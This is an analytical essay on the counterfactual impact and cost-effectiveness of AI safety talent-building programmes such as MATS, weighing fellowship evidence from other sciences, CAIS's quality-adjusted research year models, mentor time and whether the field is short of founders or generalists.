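Self-reports about causes are harder to correct. Graduates who were fed, housed and taught for three months may credit the programme with too much out of gratitude, while others may credit it with too little because they forget how unsure they were before they came. The 78% figure for publications is also weak because MATS combined "possibly" with "probably" answers, and a graduate could say that almost any later publication "possibly" depended on the programme.

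### What happened to rejected applicants in other sciences

Other sciences have better evidence because funders there kept records of the people they turned down. *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career* (Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues, 2018) studied people who applied for postdoctoral fellowships from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1996 and 2008. It compared winners with unsuccessful applicants who had similar review scores and backgrounds. A fellowship raised the chance of winning a later NIH research award by 6.3 to 8.2 percentage points, and the chance of winning an R01, a grant that marks the start of an independent research career, by 4.6 to 6.1 points.

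Unsuccessful applicants could still take a postdoctoral post on a mentor's grant, apply again or look for money elsewhere. The effects therefore measure how much more a fellowship helped than the next best option. Only NIH-funded careers count as successes, so someone who did good research with other money counts as a failure.

Another method is to compare people just above a cut-off score with people just below it, assuming the two groups are otherwise alike. Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren did this for NIH postdoctoral fellowships and found that winners published 20% more over the next five years. Heggeness and colleagues avoided this method because some parts of the NIH pass over high-ranked proposals to fund ones that better suit their priorities, so there was no clean cut-off.

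Williams's *Study*, a 2018 news report for *The Scientist*, describes how Thijs Bol and colleagues followed applicants for early-career grants from the Dutch national research funder. Over the next eight years, applicants who had just missed out won half as much grant money as those who had just succeeded, partly because they applied for less. Such a comparison therefore combines the benefit of winning with the discouragement of losing. If rejection by MATS leads people to abandon AI safety, comparing its fellows with the people it rejected would overstate how much good the programme does.

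The newest study, *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (Stavropoulou and Viney, 2026), is less encouraging. It compared 408 winners of early-career awards from the UK's Medical Research Council with 406 applicants who reached the last stage but did not win, weighting the groups to match on age, earlier publications, earlier funding and other characteristics. Winners brought in more research money afterwards, but they did not publish significantly more, and overall their work was not cited significantly more.

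Women who won awards were cited more than women who did not, while the difference among men was not significant. This does not show that women benefit more than men, which would require testing the difference between the two effects. Stavropoulou and Viney also left out 45 unsuccessful applicants who had won an award from another funder. These applicants were probably among the stronger of the unsuccessful ones, so leaving them out should have made the awards look better. This makes the lack of an effect on publications more convincing.

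These studies suggest that a fellowship helps people get the next opportunity more reliably than it improves their research, perhaps because an earlier award impresses the next committee. Hiring in AI safety could work the same way, since an employer with hundreds of applicants has good reason to interview the ones MATS has already chosen.

The sizes of the effects carry over less well. Most people in these studies had doctorates and had already committed to research, whereas a MATS fellow may be choosing between AI safety and a software job. So the effect of MATS on who enters the field could easily be larger than the NIH's few percentage points. But if it were 7 points, a cohort of 120 would add about eight researchers to the field, even if 96 of the fellows worked in it afterwards.

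### A test that safety fellowships could run

The cheapest study would use existing records. Thomas-Walters proposes that programmes use their old application scores to compare what admitted and narrowly rejected applicants were doing 18 months after the decision, which they could look up without a survey. Programmes would need past applicants' consent or another legal basis for using their data. They would also have to pool their results, since most cohorts are too small to study alone.

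*How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* uses the term "near misses" for applicants who would have been a good fit but were turned down for lack of room. There seem to be many of them, and the ranking of applicants near the cut-off is probably close to arbitrary. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior researchers and later rated them again. The average rating barely moved, but the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points out of ten. The two people who turned out best had initially been judged "somewhat above average" and "below average".

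At MATS, however, the comparison would have the same problem as at the NIH. Each mentor's group ranks its own applicants, so there is no single cut-off, and mentors may reject someone for reasons not reflected in their scores. Admitted fellows could then be better than near misses in ways the study could not correct for.

A lottery would help separate the effect of MATS from the effect of selecting strong candidates. A mentor with four places could fill three as usual and name two acceptable candidates for the fourth, and MATS would pick one of them at random. MATS has about 100 mentors in a cohort. If 30 of them agreed, each cohort would produce 30 lottery winners and 30 losers, who would differ only by chance. The waiting list of 63 suggests there are enough good candidates.

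The number of people needed depends on how large the effect is. Suppose the outcome is whether someone works full time on AI safety 18 months later, and *p₁* and *p₂* are the shares of losers and winners who do. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, each group needs about

*n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²*

The table assumes that half of the losers end up in AI safety anyway.

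| Share of winners in AI safety | Effect | People needed in each group | Cohorts, at 30 winners each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30 points | 36 | 2 |
| 70% | 20 points | 91 | about 3 |
| 60% | 10 points | 385 | 13 |
| 57% | 7 points | 794 | 27 |

With three cohorts a year, MATS could detect an effect of 20 points after one year of lotteries and another 18 months of waiting. Detecting an effect as small as the NIH's would take nine years of lotteries, so several programmes would have to take part. A one-year trial that detected no effect would still show that an effect of 30 points or more is very unlikely.

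Some losing applicants would get into MATS the next time they applied. If a quarter did, the measured difference would shrink by a quarter, and a trial designed to detect a 20-point effect would need about 162 people in each group instead of 91. Others would join a different fellowship. This matters less to a funder who wants to know what MATS adds to existing programmes, but the trial would then show little about what would happen if all the programmes closed.

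Kidd objects to randomising admissions because mentors are unpaid volunteers who want to choose their own fellows, and MATS cannot make them work with someone they do not want. He also thinks there may be only a few years until AI matches human abilities, so admitting slightly worse fellows could do real harm and results would arrive late. Letting mentors name both candidates would meet the first objection and limit the harm, because a mentor would lose at most the difference between two people they had found hard to rank. The delay is a real drawback, but MATS would learn the effect of its programme in about the time it takes to run seven or eight more cohorts, and it could do the study of old records in the meantime.

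Someone who works on ML4Good, another training programme, raised a different problem. Programmes may produce most of their value through their few best participants, and no mentor would let a lottery decide whether to admit those people. A trial would therefore measure the effect on borderline candidates, which could be much smaller or larger than the effect on the best ones. But borderline candidates are the right people to study for a funder deciding whether to pay for more places, because they would fill those places.

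Jobs alone would be a poor outcome to measure, because a fellowship can easily work as a credential. Reviewers who don't know who won the lottery could also grade each person's best piece of research after 18 months. Grades give more detail than whether someone got a job, so the study might detect an effect with fewer people, although applicants who lost the lottery and left research would have nothing to submit and would have to be scored as zero.

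A trial of applicants also cannot show whether the field as a whole gains. Suppose safety organisations would fill the same 50 vacancies with or without MATS. If fellows get jobs that equally good people would otherwise have taken, lottery winners will do much better than losers, but the number of researchers will stay the same. Thomas-Walters found that only 80,000 Hours had come close to addressing this question. 80,000 Hours noted that in 15 of its headhunting placements, the employer had not otherwise been considering the person it hired. MATS could ask its alumni's employers who their second choice was and how much worse they expected that person to be.

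## How much research does a dollar buy through training, prizes and events?

A programme that causes few new careers can still be worth funding if it is cheap. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, made the most detailed attempt to compare effects with costs. It commissioned models of seven programmes and published them in July 2023 in two posts, *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* and *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research*. The figures are old, but the models' assumptions are stated in enough detail for others to check.

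### The quality-adjusted research year

The models measure benefit in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is 2,000 hours of work, done now, by a research scientist at the peak of her productivity. She has average ability for a machine-learning researcher, and her subject is as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which means making AI models resist inputs designed to fool them. Three weights convert other kinds of work into this unit:

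- **Researcher type:** a scientist counts as 1, a professor as 10, and an engineer or doctoral student as 0.1.
- **Ability:** the average is 1, and someone whose hour is worth ten average hours counts as 10.
- **Relevance:** adversarial robustness counts as 1. Research on trojans, hidden flaws that make a model misbehave when it meets a certain trigger, counts as 10. Work that CAIS thinks has little to do with safety counts as 0.

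The weights multiply, so an hour from a professor of average ability who studies trojans is worth 100 hours from a scientist who studies adversarial robustness. The same hour from a doctoral student is worth one. Over a whole career,

*QARYs per participant = type × ability × ∫₀⁶⁰ (research time × relevance × productivity × discount × chance of staying in AI) dt*

where *t* is in years and the discount makes research worth 20% less for each year it is delayed. The models then compare the world with the programme to the world without it:

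*cost-effectiveness = (expected QARYs with the programme − expected QARYs without it) / cost in millions of dollars*

In a simple example from CAIS, a programme spends $100,000 on 100 scientists, each of whom has a 1% chance of moving from irrelevant work to adversarial robustness for 60 years. Without discounting, that is 100 × 0.01 × 60 = 60 QARYs, or 600 per $1 million, although on average only one scientist changes subject.

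### The results

The table combines the results of both posts. The two baselines show what CAIS thinks the money would achieve if spent directly on research.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| MLSS, a summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| *Baseline: doctoral student, five years* | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
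| University student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| *Baseline: scientist, one year* | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, a prize contest | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Cheaper workshop (hypothetical) | $35,000 | 250 | 7,000 |
| Prize for research on power aversion (hypothetical) | $50,000 | 490 | 9,900 |
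| NeurIPS social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

The social comes out about 6,000 times as cost-effective as the Atlas Fellowship, a ten-day programme that gave scholarships to secondary-school students. Much of the gap comes from cost per participant. The social cost about $15 per person, while the student models imply that Atlas had about 110 participants at roughly $80,000 each. Each undergraduate stipend in the student group cost about $2,000. Atlas did slightly better than the student group per participant, with about 0.4 QARYs against 0.3. It also had aims beyond technical AI safety research, which the model does not count. Atlas's organisers were too busy to discuss the inputs, so CAIS leaned towards optimistic ones.

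Professional programmes also benefit from reaching people who already do research. Students take years to start, so the value of their work is discounted for the delay.

The workshop has diminishing returns. The cheaper version has $75,000 less in awards and produces 250 QARYs instead of 360. The extra $75,000 therefore buys about 1,500 QARYs per $1 million, which is less than half the workshop's average but still far more than either baseline.

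### Rebuilding the estimate for the social

It seems odd that a $5,200 social could produce 150 years of research. A reader of the post ran the published code and printed some of its inputs. These, together with the effect of the time adjustments, reproduce the result:

*310 attendees × 2.2 × 0.0514 × 4.3 years ≈ 150 QARYs*

CAIS counted roughly everyone who stayed for more than five minutes as an attendee. The 2.2 is the attendees' average weight for researcher type, which is above 1 because each professor counts as 10. The 0.0514 is the average rise in the relevance of their research, from 0.206 to 0.2574. The 4.3 is what remains of a 60-year career after adjusting for discounting, productivity and leaving AI.

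The rise in relevance is the hardest input to justify. The code calculates it as (0.2 × 3 + 0.2 × 100) / 400. CAIS seems to have expected 0.2 attendees to move to a subject with a relevance of 3 and another 0.2 to move to one with a relevance of 100, then averaged the gain over 400 attendees. If so, nearly all of the 150 QARYs come from a 20% chance that one attendee takes up highly relevant research and stays with it.

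The estimate of 150 QARYs equals only a year and a half of work by an average scientist on a subject with a relevance of 100, so half a QARY per attendee is less surprising for a social than the reader thought. A 20% chance of moving one of several hundred people into such work is not absurd, but CAIS did not base it on any measurement. The reader also noticed that the code divides by 400 attendees, while the model's estimate of attendance is about 310. Using the same number in both places would raise the result to about 190 QARYs.

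The next table changes the assumptions while keeping the cost at $5,200.

| Assumption | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 150 | 29,000 |
| Half the attendance | 75 | 14,400 |
| Half the rise in relevance | 75 | 14,400 |
| Both halved | 38 | 7,200 |
| A professor counts the same as a scientist | at most 69 | at most 13,200 |
| The change in research lasts one year | 31 | 6,000 |

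Even with attendance and the rise in relevance both halved, the social is about 42 times as cost-effective as funding the scientist. The chance of converting one attendee would have to fall from 1 in 5 to about 1 in 850 for the two to be equally cost-effective. So the social was probably a good use of $5,200 even if the estimate is badly wrong. But a funder could not spend much this way, because a million dollars would pay for about 190 such socials and there are not 190 conferences a year like NeurIPS. CAIS itself expected socials to scale much less well than workshops and prizes.

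### Is the comparison with direct funding fair?

The baseline scientist has an ability of 10 and moves from irrelevant work to research on trojans, which has a relevance of 10. Her year therefore comes to 100 QARYs, which small adjustments for time and productivity reduce to 84. The doctoral student has the same ability and subject but counts as a tenth of a scientist and is about half as productive as she will be at her peak. Over five years, with an average discount of about a half, her work comes to 12.5 QARYs, or 8.7 with more exact inputs.

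If the scientist were of average ability, her year would be worth 8.4 QARYs, or 17 per $1 million. The student group would then be about eight times as cost-effective as funding her, instead of slightly less cost-effective. One reader asked where the ability of 10 came from, because every ability setting in the published code seemed to be 1. A reply to an earlier question had confirmed that the published baselines do use 10. It remains unclear whether the public code reproduces those baselines, and whether a funder can reliably find people with an ability of 10.

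The comparison also favours the programmes because CAIS stops counting the scientist's work when her grant ends, but counts social attendees' research for the rest of their careers. If the grant moved her into trojans research permanently and someone else paid her afterwards, it would produce about 430 QARYs, or 860 per $1 million. That is more than any of the student programmes or the trojan contest, but less than the workshop or the social.

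The models also leave out the salaries of the people who do the resulting research. This hardly matters for the social, since universities and companies already employ most of the attendees. It matters more for a student whose later salary comes from the funders who paid for the course. The scientist's $500,000 pays for her research itself, while the student group's $350,000 pays only for persuading people to do research.

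### Guessed inputs

CAIS describes its assumptions as "first-pass guesses, not truths set in stone". People who had run such programmes supplied most of them without much thought, and CAIS then adjusted them to make them consistent and to resolve disagreements with its own staff.

One reader asked how CAIS knew how many people the social and the workshop had converted. CAIS replied that it had asked practitioners what participants worked on before and after, then multiplied their answers by its own relevance weights. It said it would prefer to survey participants in future. It also defended the ranking of the programmes, noting that the assumed change in relevance differs only about twofold between them, whereas cost per participant differs about 20-fold and the average weight for researcher type about sevenfold.

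The reader was rightly unconvinced. If workshops convert 100 times as many people as socials, the ranking reverses. The assumed effects are similar because practitioners guessed similar numbers, which is weak evidence that the real effects are.

CAIS's relevance weights matter just as much. The hypothetical prize is the same as the trojan contest, except that it has $15,000 less in awards and its subject is power aversion, which means designing AI systems that do not seek power. CAIS gives this subject a relevance of 100, and the estimate rises from 26 QARYs to 490. Someone who thought trojans and power aversion equally important would have no reason to prefer the new prize except its lower cost. CAIS accepts that plausible views about relevance could change the results by a factor of a thousand or more.

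Other inputs matter less. When CAIS varied wages, job prospects and the gaps between researcher types, most student results changed by less than a factor of about three. A change of that size is enough to reverse the order of the student group (140) and the scientist (170), but far too small to put Atlas ahead of the social.

The costs include the time staff spend on a programme, which makes the result for the social sensitive to labour costs. In one test, CAIS raised hours and wages so that labour became about 2.4 times as expensive. If the social's fixed costs of $2,700 are all labour, they would rise to about $6,400, which is more than its whole budget and would leave no money for the event in the model. With a larger budget, the social could still go ahead, at about 17,000 QARYs per $1 million.

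A more basic limitation is that QARYs count only research, so the models give no value to work by politicians, lobbyists and military leaders. A fellowship that places half its graduates in government would appear to waste half its money, so a funder cannot use QARYs to choose between research and policy training. CAIS suggested setting an exchange rate between QARYs and other goods, or estimating how much each reduces the risk itself, but either would add another contestable guess.

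More recent models have similar problems. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* (2026) estimates the value of a career in AI safety. One of its sources for when advanced AI will arrive is a January 2026 forecast attributed to the group Samotsvety. A reader pointed out that this forecast probably does not exist, although several websites refer to it.

### What a fellow costs now

The programmes in the 2023 models were mostly short or part-time, and a full-time fellowship costs much more per person. In an appeal for its 2026 programmes, MATS put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800. This marginal cost presumably excludes staff and offices that MATS would need anyway.

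The cost may well have risen since. For winter 2027, MATS offers a stipend of $6,400 a month and a computing budget of up to $16,000 a month on technical tracks, or $8,000 on others. Over 12 weeks, that is up to $62,000 for a technical fellow and $40,000 for the rest. In summer 2026, the stipend and computing budget together came to $27,000. Fellows need not spend the whole computing budget, so the actual cost could be well below the maximum. None of these figures includes housing, meals, travel, staff, extensions or mentors' unpaid time.

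Providing researchers with a place to live and work is cheaper. CEEALAR, formerly the EA Hotel, houses about 20 researchers and entrepreneurs from the effective altruism movement at a time. Its full budget for 2026 is £270,000 ($355,000), or about $17,800 per place for a year. CEEALAR claims that residents get 106% more done than they otherwise would have. If a resident would otherwise have done half a year of research, a place adds about 0.53 years of research, at about $33,500 per added year. That would be very cheap, but the productivity figure is CEEALAR's own, and not all residents work on existential risk.

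### From cost per fellow to cost per career

The cost of one additional researcher is the cost per fellow divided by how much the fellowship raises each fellow's chance of working in the field. Nobody knows the size of that increase for MATS. The table uses both the $40,800 and the $62,000 maximum for a technical fellow's stipend and computing power.

| Rise in a fellow's chance of working in AI safety | Cost per extra researcher at $40,800 | At $62,000 |
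|---|---|---|
| 80 percentage points | $51,000 | $78,000 |
| 30 points | $136,000 | $207,000 |
| 20 points | $204,000 | $310,000 |
| 7 points | $583,000 | $886,000 |

The top row is too generous, because it assumes that no alumnus now in the field would have entered it without MATS. The bottom row uses an effect about as large as the one Heggeness and colleagues found for NIH fellowships. All four rows leave out the benefit from fellows who would have entered the field anyway but started sooner or did better work because of MATS.

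CAIS's method can convert these costs into QARYs. If each extra researcher is an average scientist who works on a subject with a relevance of 10 for the rest of her career, she would produce about 43 QARYs after discounting. At $204,000 per extra researcher, MATS would produce about 210 QARYs per $1 million, slightly more than CAIS's exceptional scientist. With a 7-point effect, it would produce about 74.

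A similar calculation exists for AI Safety Camp, where newcomers work on research projects in teams. Arb Research, a research consultancy, estimated in its *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* that the camp turns 5% to 10% of its participants into AI safety researchers, with 7.9% as its best single estimate. If nobody who didn't answer the survey had changed career because of the camp, the rate would be 4 in 249, or 1.6%. If the camp cost $2,000 per participant, for example, one new researcher would cost about $25,000 at the 7.9% rate and $125,000 at the 1.6% rate.

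The assessment's author later tried converting the result into QARYs. At $30,000 per new researcher and ten years of research each, the camp would produce 333 QARYs per $1 million. Applying CAIS's discount and counting only half the recruits as scientists reduced this to about 75, and a three-year delay before they started would halve that. None of these figures includes CAIS's relevance weights, which would make all three ten times as high if the recruits worked on trojans. The student group's 140 therefore doesn't show that it is better than the camp.

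*Field Building Analysis*, a wiki page, puts the cost of one career change at $5,000 to $40,000, with ARENA near the low end and MATS near the high end. These numbers deserve little weight. The high end is about what MATS spends on one additional fellow, so it could be right only if almost every fellow changed career because of MATS.

None of these estimates include the costs to applicants. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated* argues that someone who cares a lot about having a direct impact can reasonably attempt a career change that will probably fail. Judging whether advice to try does more good than harm would require data on success rates and candidate quality, which are unavailable, according to the essay. If four people fail for every one who succeeds, and each loses $20,000 in earnings, they lose $80,000 in total, nearly twice what MATS spends on an additional fellow.

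Dividing grants by the field's growth gives a cruder check. If the field of 1,100 people grew by 40% in the year after Bergal's team gave away $150 million, it would gain 440 people, at about $340,000 in grants per person. This is too high as a cost of recruitment because some of the money went to people already in the field or to work on other risks. But it is also too low, because other funders paid for some of the growth and some would have happened without any grants.

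## What does talent-building take away from technical research?

Most estimates of a fellowship's cost leave out the unpaid time of its mentors, who are usually researchers themselves. Talent-building also employs people who could have done research and spends money that could have funded it. How much these losses matter depends on what the field is short of.

### What a mentor gives up

When MATS surveyed the mentors of its winter 2023–24 programme, 95% said that taking one more fellow would have slowed their own projects. For 74%, mentoring took time away from the projects they were pursuing outside MATS. The other 26% would have spent some of that time on projects they could not fit in during the programme. One in five mentors also said an extra fellow would have left less time for their other fellows.

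Fellows reported a median of two hours and a mean of three hours of communication with a mentor each week. At two hours each, a mentor of four fellows spends eight hours a week on them, or 80 hours over the ten weeks, which is a fifth of her working time. At three hours each, she spends 120. These figures may be too high, because four fellows in the same meeting would each report the same hour. But they leave out the time spent choosing fellows, which can be considerable. Neel Nanda taught 30 people remotely for about a month before picking ten.

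To see what fellows must produce in return, let *m* be the hours a week a mentor spends on each fellow, and *r* the hours a week each fellow saves her by doing work she would have done herself. Let *k* be the number of hours of a fellow's research that are worth one hour of hers. If fellows work 40 hours a week, mentoring pays for itself within the programme when

*extra share of a fellow's research = k × (m − r) / 40*

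or more. "Extra" means research that would not have happened if the mentor had turned the fellow down. The number of fellows cancels out. With *k* = 4 and no help in return, the mentor of four gives up 80 hours, which are worth 320 hours of a fellow's research. Her fellows work 1,600 hours between them, so a fifth of their research has to be extra.

The survey suggests a *k* of about 4, based on the value mentors and fellows put on their own hours. The weights CAIS gave to scientists and doctoral students imply a *k* of 10.

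| Value of a mentor's hour, in fellow hours | Net cost of 1 hour a week per fellow | 2 hours | 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 10 | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| 20 | 50% | 100% | 150% |

About 37% of that winter's fellows expected to do alignment research even without MATS. If MATS added nothing to their research, and the other fellows would have done none without it, then 63% of the fellows' work happened because of MATS. That share is enough to make up for the mentor's time in most of the table's cases, but not when a mentor's hour is worth 20 of a fellow's and the mentor gets little help in return.

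How much help mentors get back seems to vary a lot. One said a project to benchmark interpretability methods wouldn't be getting done otherwise. Vanessa Kosoy, who had also mentored in the previous cohort, hired one of her fellows to work on her research agenda. But many fewer mentors said MATS had advanced their own agendas than had expected it to. MATS thinks first-time mentors had hoped for more than anyone can do in ten weeks. One mentor valued the practice more than the research, and guessed it had sped up their development as a mentor by three to six months.

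Most of the return on mentoring probably comes later, from the mentees' careers. A mentor who spends 80 hours on four people gives up 0.04 of a 2,000-hour research year. If that raised each person's chance of a ten-year research career by 7 percentage points, roughly the size of the NIH effect, it would add 2.8 research years, or 70 times what the mentor gave up. Even if an hour of her time is worth ten of theirs, the gain would be seven times the loss.

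She cannot claim all of that, though, because the fellows also needed a stipend, an office and a programme to join, and another mentor might have taken them. One mentor in the survey believed at least one of their fellows had an offer from somebody else. MATS was short of money that winter and gave most mentors fewer fellows than they had asked for, so if she had withdrawn, MATS could have given her places to other mentors. Her contribution would then be only the difference between her mentoring and theirs.

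### Are mentors scarce?

Mentoring takes up little of the field's total research time. If 2,000 research fellows in 2026 each get two hours a week for ten weeks, that would take 40,000 hours of mentors' time, or 20 research years. This is about 3% of a year's work by the 600 technical staff McAleese counted in 2025. But newcomers cannot mentor each other very well. If only 100 people were experienced enough to mentor, each would lose a fifth of the year to it.

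MATS accepted almost everyone who offered to mentor in summer 2023, but it no longer seems short of volunteers. Kidd (2025), in *AI safety undervalues founders*, reports that mentor applications are growing by 50% a year, and he says in the comments that MATS accepted just 27% of mentor applicants for winter 2026. The people MATS rejects may be much worse mentors than the ones it accepts, so good mentors could still be scarce. Programmes that attract mentors less easily than MATS may also still be short of them.

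### Bergal's claim about staff

In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal wants more than a few hours a week from researchers. She thinks many of the marginal hires at organisations such as Apollo, Redwood, METR, RAND and Anthropic's safety teams would do more good by founding a capacity-building organisation or joining one early. A marginal hire is someone the organisation could only just justify taking on, so she is not asking its best researchers to leave.

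Bergal relies on intuition here, accepts that people could make a variety of plausible cases, and funds many of the organisations she would like people to join. Part of her confidence comes from her own career. In 2021 she split her time between technical grants and capacity-building grants, and she later moved entirely to capacity building because she thought that team was several times as impactful, perhaps ten times. She now thinks the opportunities in technical grantmaking are significantly better than in 2021, so her earlier comparison is weak evidence about where someone should work today.

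Bergal collected reactions from four people who do not work on capacity-building. Of her two colleagues at Coefficient Giving, Julian Hazell would move "a decent number of people" from research and policy into capacity-building, and Trevor Levin said that many projects need a founder or a couple more great hires. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood did not know how many marginal hires could do what she described, but thought those who could should strongly consider it.

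Shlegeris thinks MATS has been at least competitive with Redwood, and said that any rule of thumb against joining MATS early had turned out badly wrong. That is a fair point about MATS, but MATS is one of the most successful programmes of its kind, so someone who leaves research to start a new one should expect to do worse on average.

80,000 Hours reports that leaders of organisations across the field broadly agreed that many people in direct roles should be doing talent-building instead. This evidence is less independent than it looks, because Coefficient Giving funds 80,000 Hours and Bergal commented on a draft of the guide.

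A better argument for the claim depends on who would otherwise fill each job. Suppose a research organisation's preferred candidate would add one research year per year and its second choice would add 0.8. If the preferred candidate goes elsewhere, the organisation loses only 0.2. Now suppose she runs a fellowship instead, in a job that would otherwise have stayed vacant, and this leads to 0.5 extra research years per year. She does more good running the fellowship, because the 0.5 she adds there is more than the 0.2 lost at the research organisation.

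The example's conclusion reverses if the research post is the one with no good second choice, and 80,000 Hours says there is often a significant gap between the best candidate and the next. Hiring the second choice may also leave a vacancy at another safety organisation. So whether Bergal's claim holds could easily vary from one METR hire to another.

### What the money could have bought

Going by the grants on its website, Coefficient Giving gave roughly $400 million to AI safety in 2025, so the $150 million from Bergal's team may have been more than a third of the total. Her team's 11 staff are also a third of all the people who make AI grants there. (The two figures do not cover quite the same grants, since Bergal's team also funds some work on other risks.)

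If a research scientist costs $500,000 a year, as CAIS assumed, $150 million would pay for 300 of them for a year, half as many people as McAleese found in technical AI safety. But there were probably not 300 good scientists free to hire in 2025. A funder would have had to hire scientists away from other safety organisations, which adds little, or persuade and train newcomers, which is capacity-building. Some of the $150 million also paid for research directly, because fellows on a stipend spend most of their time on research.

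The trade-off between funding talent-building and funding technical research may be weakening. A reader of Bergal's post expected far more money soon, from Anthropic staff giving away part of their wealth and from a public increasingly worried about AI. If so, funders would run out of good people and projects before they ran out of money. They may also run out of time to assess proposals. According to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, the field will probably need dozens of new grantmakers, and there may be only 30 to 60 in the world.

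### Research also brings people in

Ryan Greenblatt suggests that researchers do more capacity-building themselves, so many people would each give up a few hours of research a week. Under Bergal's proposal, some people would leave research altogether.

Talent-building and technical research depend on each other. A fellowship needs mentors with current research experience and organisations that will hire its graduates. Adam Kaufman's path to a job at Redwood involved both kinds of work. He told Bergal that Harvard's AI safety student group was fairly decisive in getting him to take the subject seriously. At one of its retreats he met Shlegeris, which he thinks probably led to his job, and he then came to Redwood through MATS. He also said he could not have taken the job without first interning at Redwood.

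Good research can attract people by itself, because it shows that there is something useful to do. In Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey, 12 people named Bostrom's writing among their main influences and 12 named Toby Ord's, compared with six for MATS, which was still new. Redwood and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were the research organisations named most often. Nine people named Redwood, but seven of them meant one of its training bootcamps, MLAB or REMIX. The survey therefore gives little support to the idea that researchers can rely on good papers alone to recruit people.

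80,000 Hours similarly says that an academic job may be an exceptional researcher's best opportunity to build the field as well as to do research, but only if she spends time on the parts of the job that develop talent, such as mentoring.

### Which people are in short supply?

Kairos and Constellation think that one of the field's largest gaps is in generalists, meaning people who run programmes, manage staff, organise events, recruit or make grants. They expect about 300 people to finish non-research fellowships in 2026, compared with 2,000 in research fellowships. Those 300 are training for a wide range of roles, and Kairos and Constellation estimate that only five to ten people a year go from these programmes into jobs as generalists who build the field. BlueDot Impact alone wants 30 new staff, though not all of them will be generalists.

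The ratio of 300 to 2,000 is not enough to show a shortage of generalists. Kairos and Constellation also say that a few hundred people now do non-research work in AI safety, compared with a few thousand researchers. Both ratios are around one to ten, so the fellowships may be training each group roughly in proportion to its present size. Establishing whether there are too few generalists requires looking at how hard it is to fill their jobs.

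The evidence is mostly anecdotal, but it suggests that research jobs attract more qualified applicants than other jobs do. Kairos and Constellation say that research vacancies often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies may attract hundreds of applicants but only zero to five who are qualified. 80,000 Hours gives the example of IAPS, a policy institute that received thousands of applications for one round of its fellowship but heard from only a few qualified people when it advertised a job helping to run the fellowship.

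The number of applicants per job can overstate the number of candidates, because one person may apply for many jobs. Suppose there are 50 research vacancies and 100 qualified researchers, each of whom applies for 20. Each employer sees 40 qualified applicants on average, yet there are only two people for each job. This may be why 80,000 Hours reports that the best candidates get several offers while Kairos and Constellation report dozens of qualified applicants. The shortage of generalists may also be worse than applicant counts suggest, since the five qualified applicants for each job could be the same five people.

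The other difficulty is that people in the field disagree about who is qualified. Kairos and Constellation require strong commitment to the mission, meaningful knowledge of AI safety and general competence. They accept that experienced accountants, lawyers and human-resources staff can do their jobs without knowing the field, but think someone who runs a programme needs to know it well enough to spot opportunities. Several people interviewed in a separate inquiry into generalist roles thought that a senior professional could learn enough about AI safety in weeks, whereas a newcomer needs years to acquire a senior professional's judgement and contacts. A participant in a career bootcamp described several capable generalists who were looking for work and could not get into the field without a referral.

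If these people are right, part of the shortage comes from how organisations hire, so organisations could reduce it by considering outsiders more seriously. That would take much less away from research than moving researchers out of it. Kairos and Constellation also have a stake in this, since they made their case while announcing a new residency for generalists. They claim only that generalists are harder to find than researchers, not that a generalist does more good.

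### Kidd's case for founders

Kidd thinks the field is especially short of founders. By his figures, applications from mentors are growing by 50% a year and those from fellows even faster, but the number of working researchers is growing by only 25%. At that rate, the field would grow about sixfold in eight years. Kidd would like it to grow 10- to 100-fold in that time, which would require annual growth of 33% to 78%, and he doubts that existing organisations can achieve this by each hiring a few more people.

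Kidd gives several reasons why founders are rare. Research jobs in AI safety bring more status and usually more pay. People who worry about AI catastrophe tend to be sceptical and averse to risk, which is unusual in founders. Funders have also sometimes discouraged young organisations from growing quickly. Kidd calls his post "a lot of hot takes" with less support than he would like, and notes that he is a founder himself.

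One critic argued that anyone who only wants a bigger field should join Anthropic, Google DeepMind or another large employer, which can absorb plenty of talent. In the critic's view, the best safety organisations came from people who also wrote a lot and developed their own understanding of the problem. Leaders of training charities need good research judgement because a charity that trains people for useless research can carry on as long as its funders like it, whereas a company with a useless product eventually loses its customers. Another critic thought multiplier effects were hard to achieve and easy to overestimate, because recruits tend to drift towards easier problems that don't matter.

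Kidd agreed that the founder of a research organisation should often lead its research too, but he did not think this applied to every organisation in the field. He thought a great founder would achieve more by starting something new than by joining a large employer.

If the critics are right about who makes a good founder, new organisations take some of the field's best researchers away from research. Suppose a founder who produces as much research as three average researchers opens an organisation with ten posts. If seven of her staff would otherwise have found safety jobs elsewhere, the field gains three researchers but loses the equivalent of three, so it gains nothing that year. If all ten would otherwise have left the field, it gains the equivalent of seven researchers overall.

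### One more fellow or one more job

Whether another fellowship place or another job adds more depends on which the field is short of. In the table, 2,000 fellows finish in a year and safety organisations have 300 research vacancies. The share of fellows good enough to hire is an assumption.

| Share of fellows good enough to hire | Qualified fellows | Hired | Researchers added by 100 more fellows | Researchers added by 10 more posts |
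|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 400 | 300 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 in 10 | 200 | 200 | 10 | 0 |

In the first row, training more people only increases competition for jobs, although employers may get slightly better researchers. Founding an organisation, or enabling an existing one to grow, adds researchers directly. In the second row, new posts stay empty or take people from other safety organisations, so an extra mentor or a better course would do more good.

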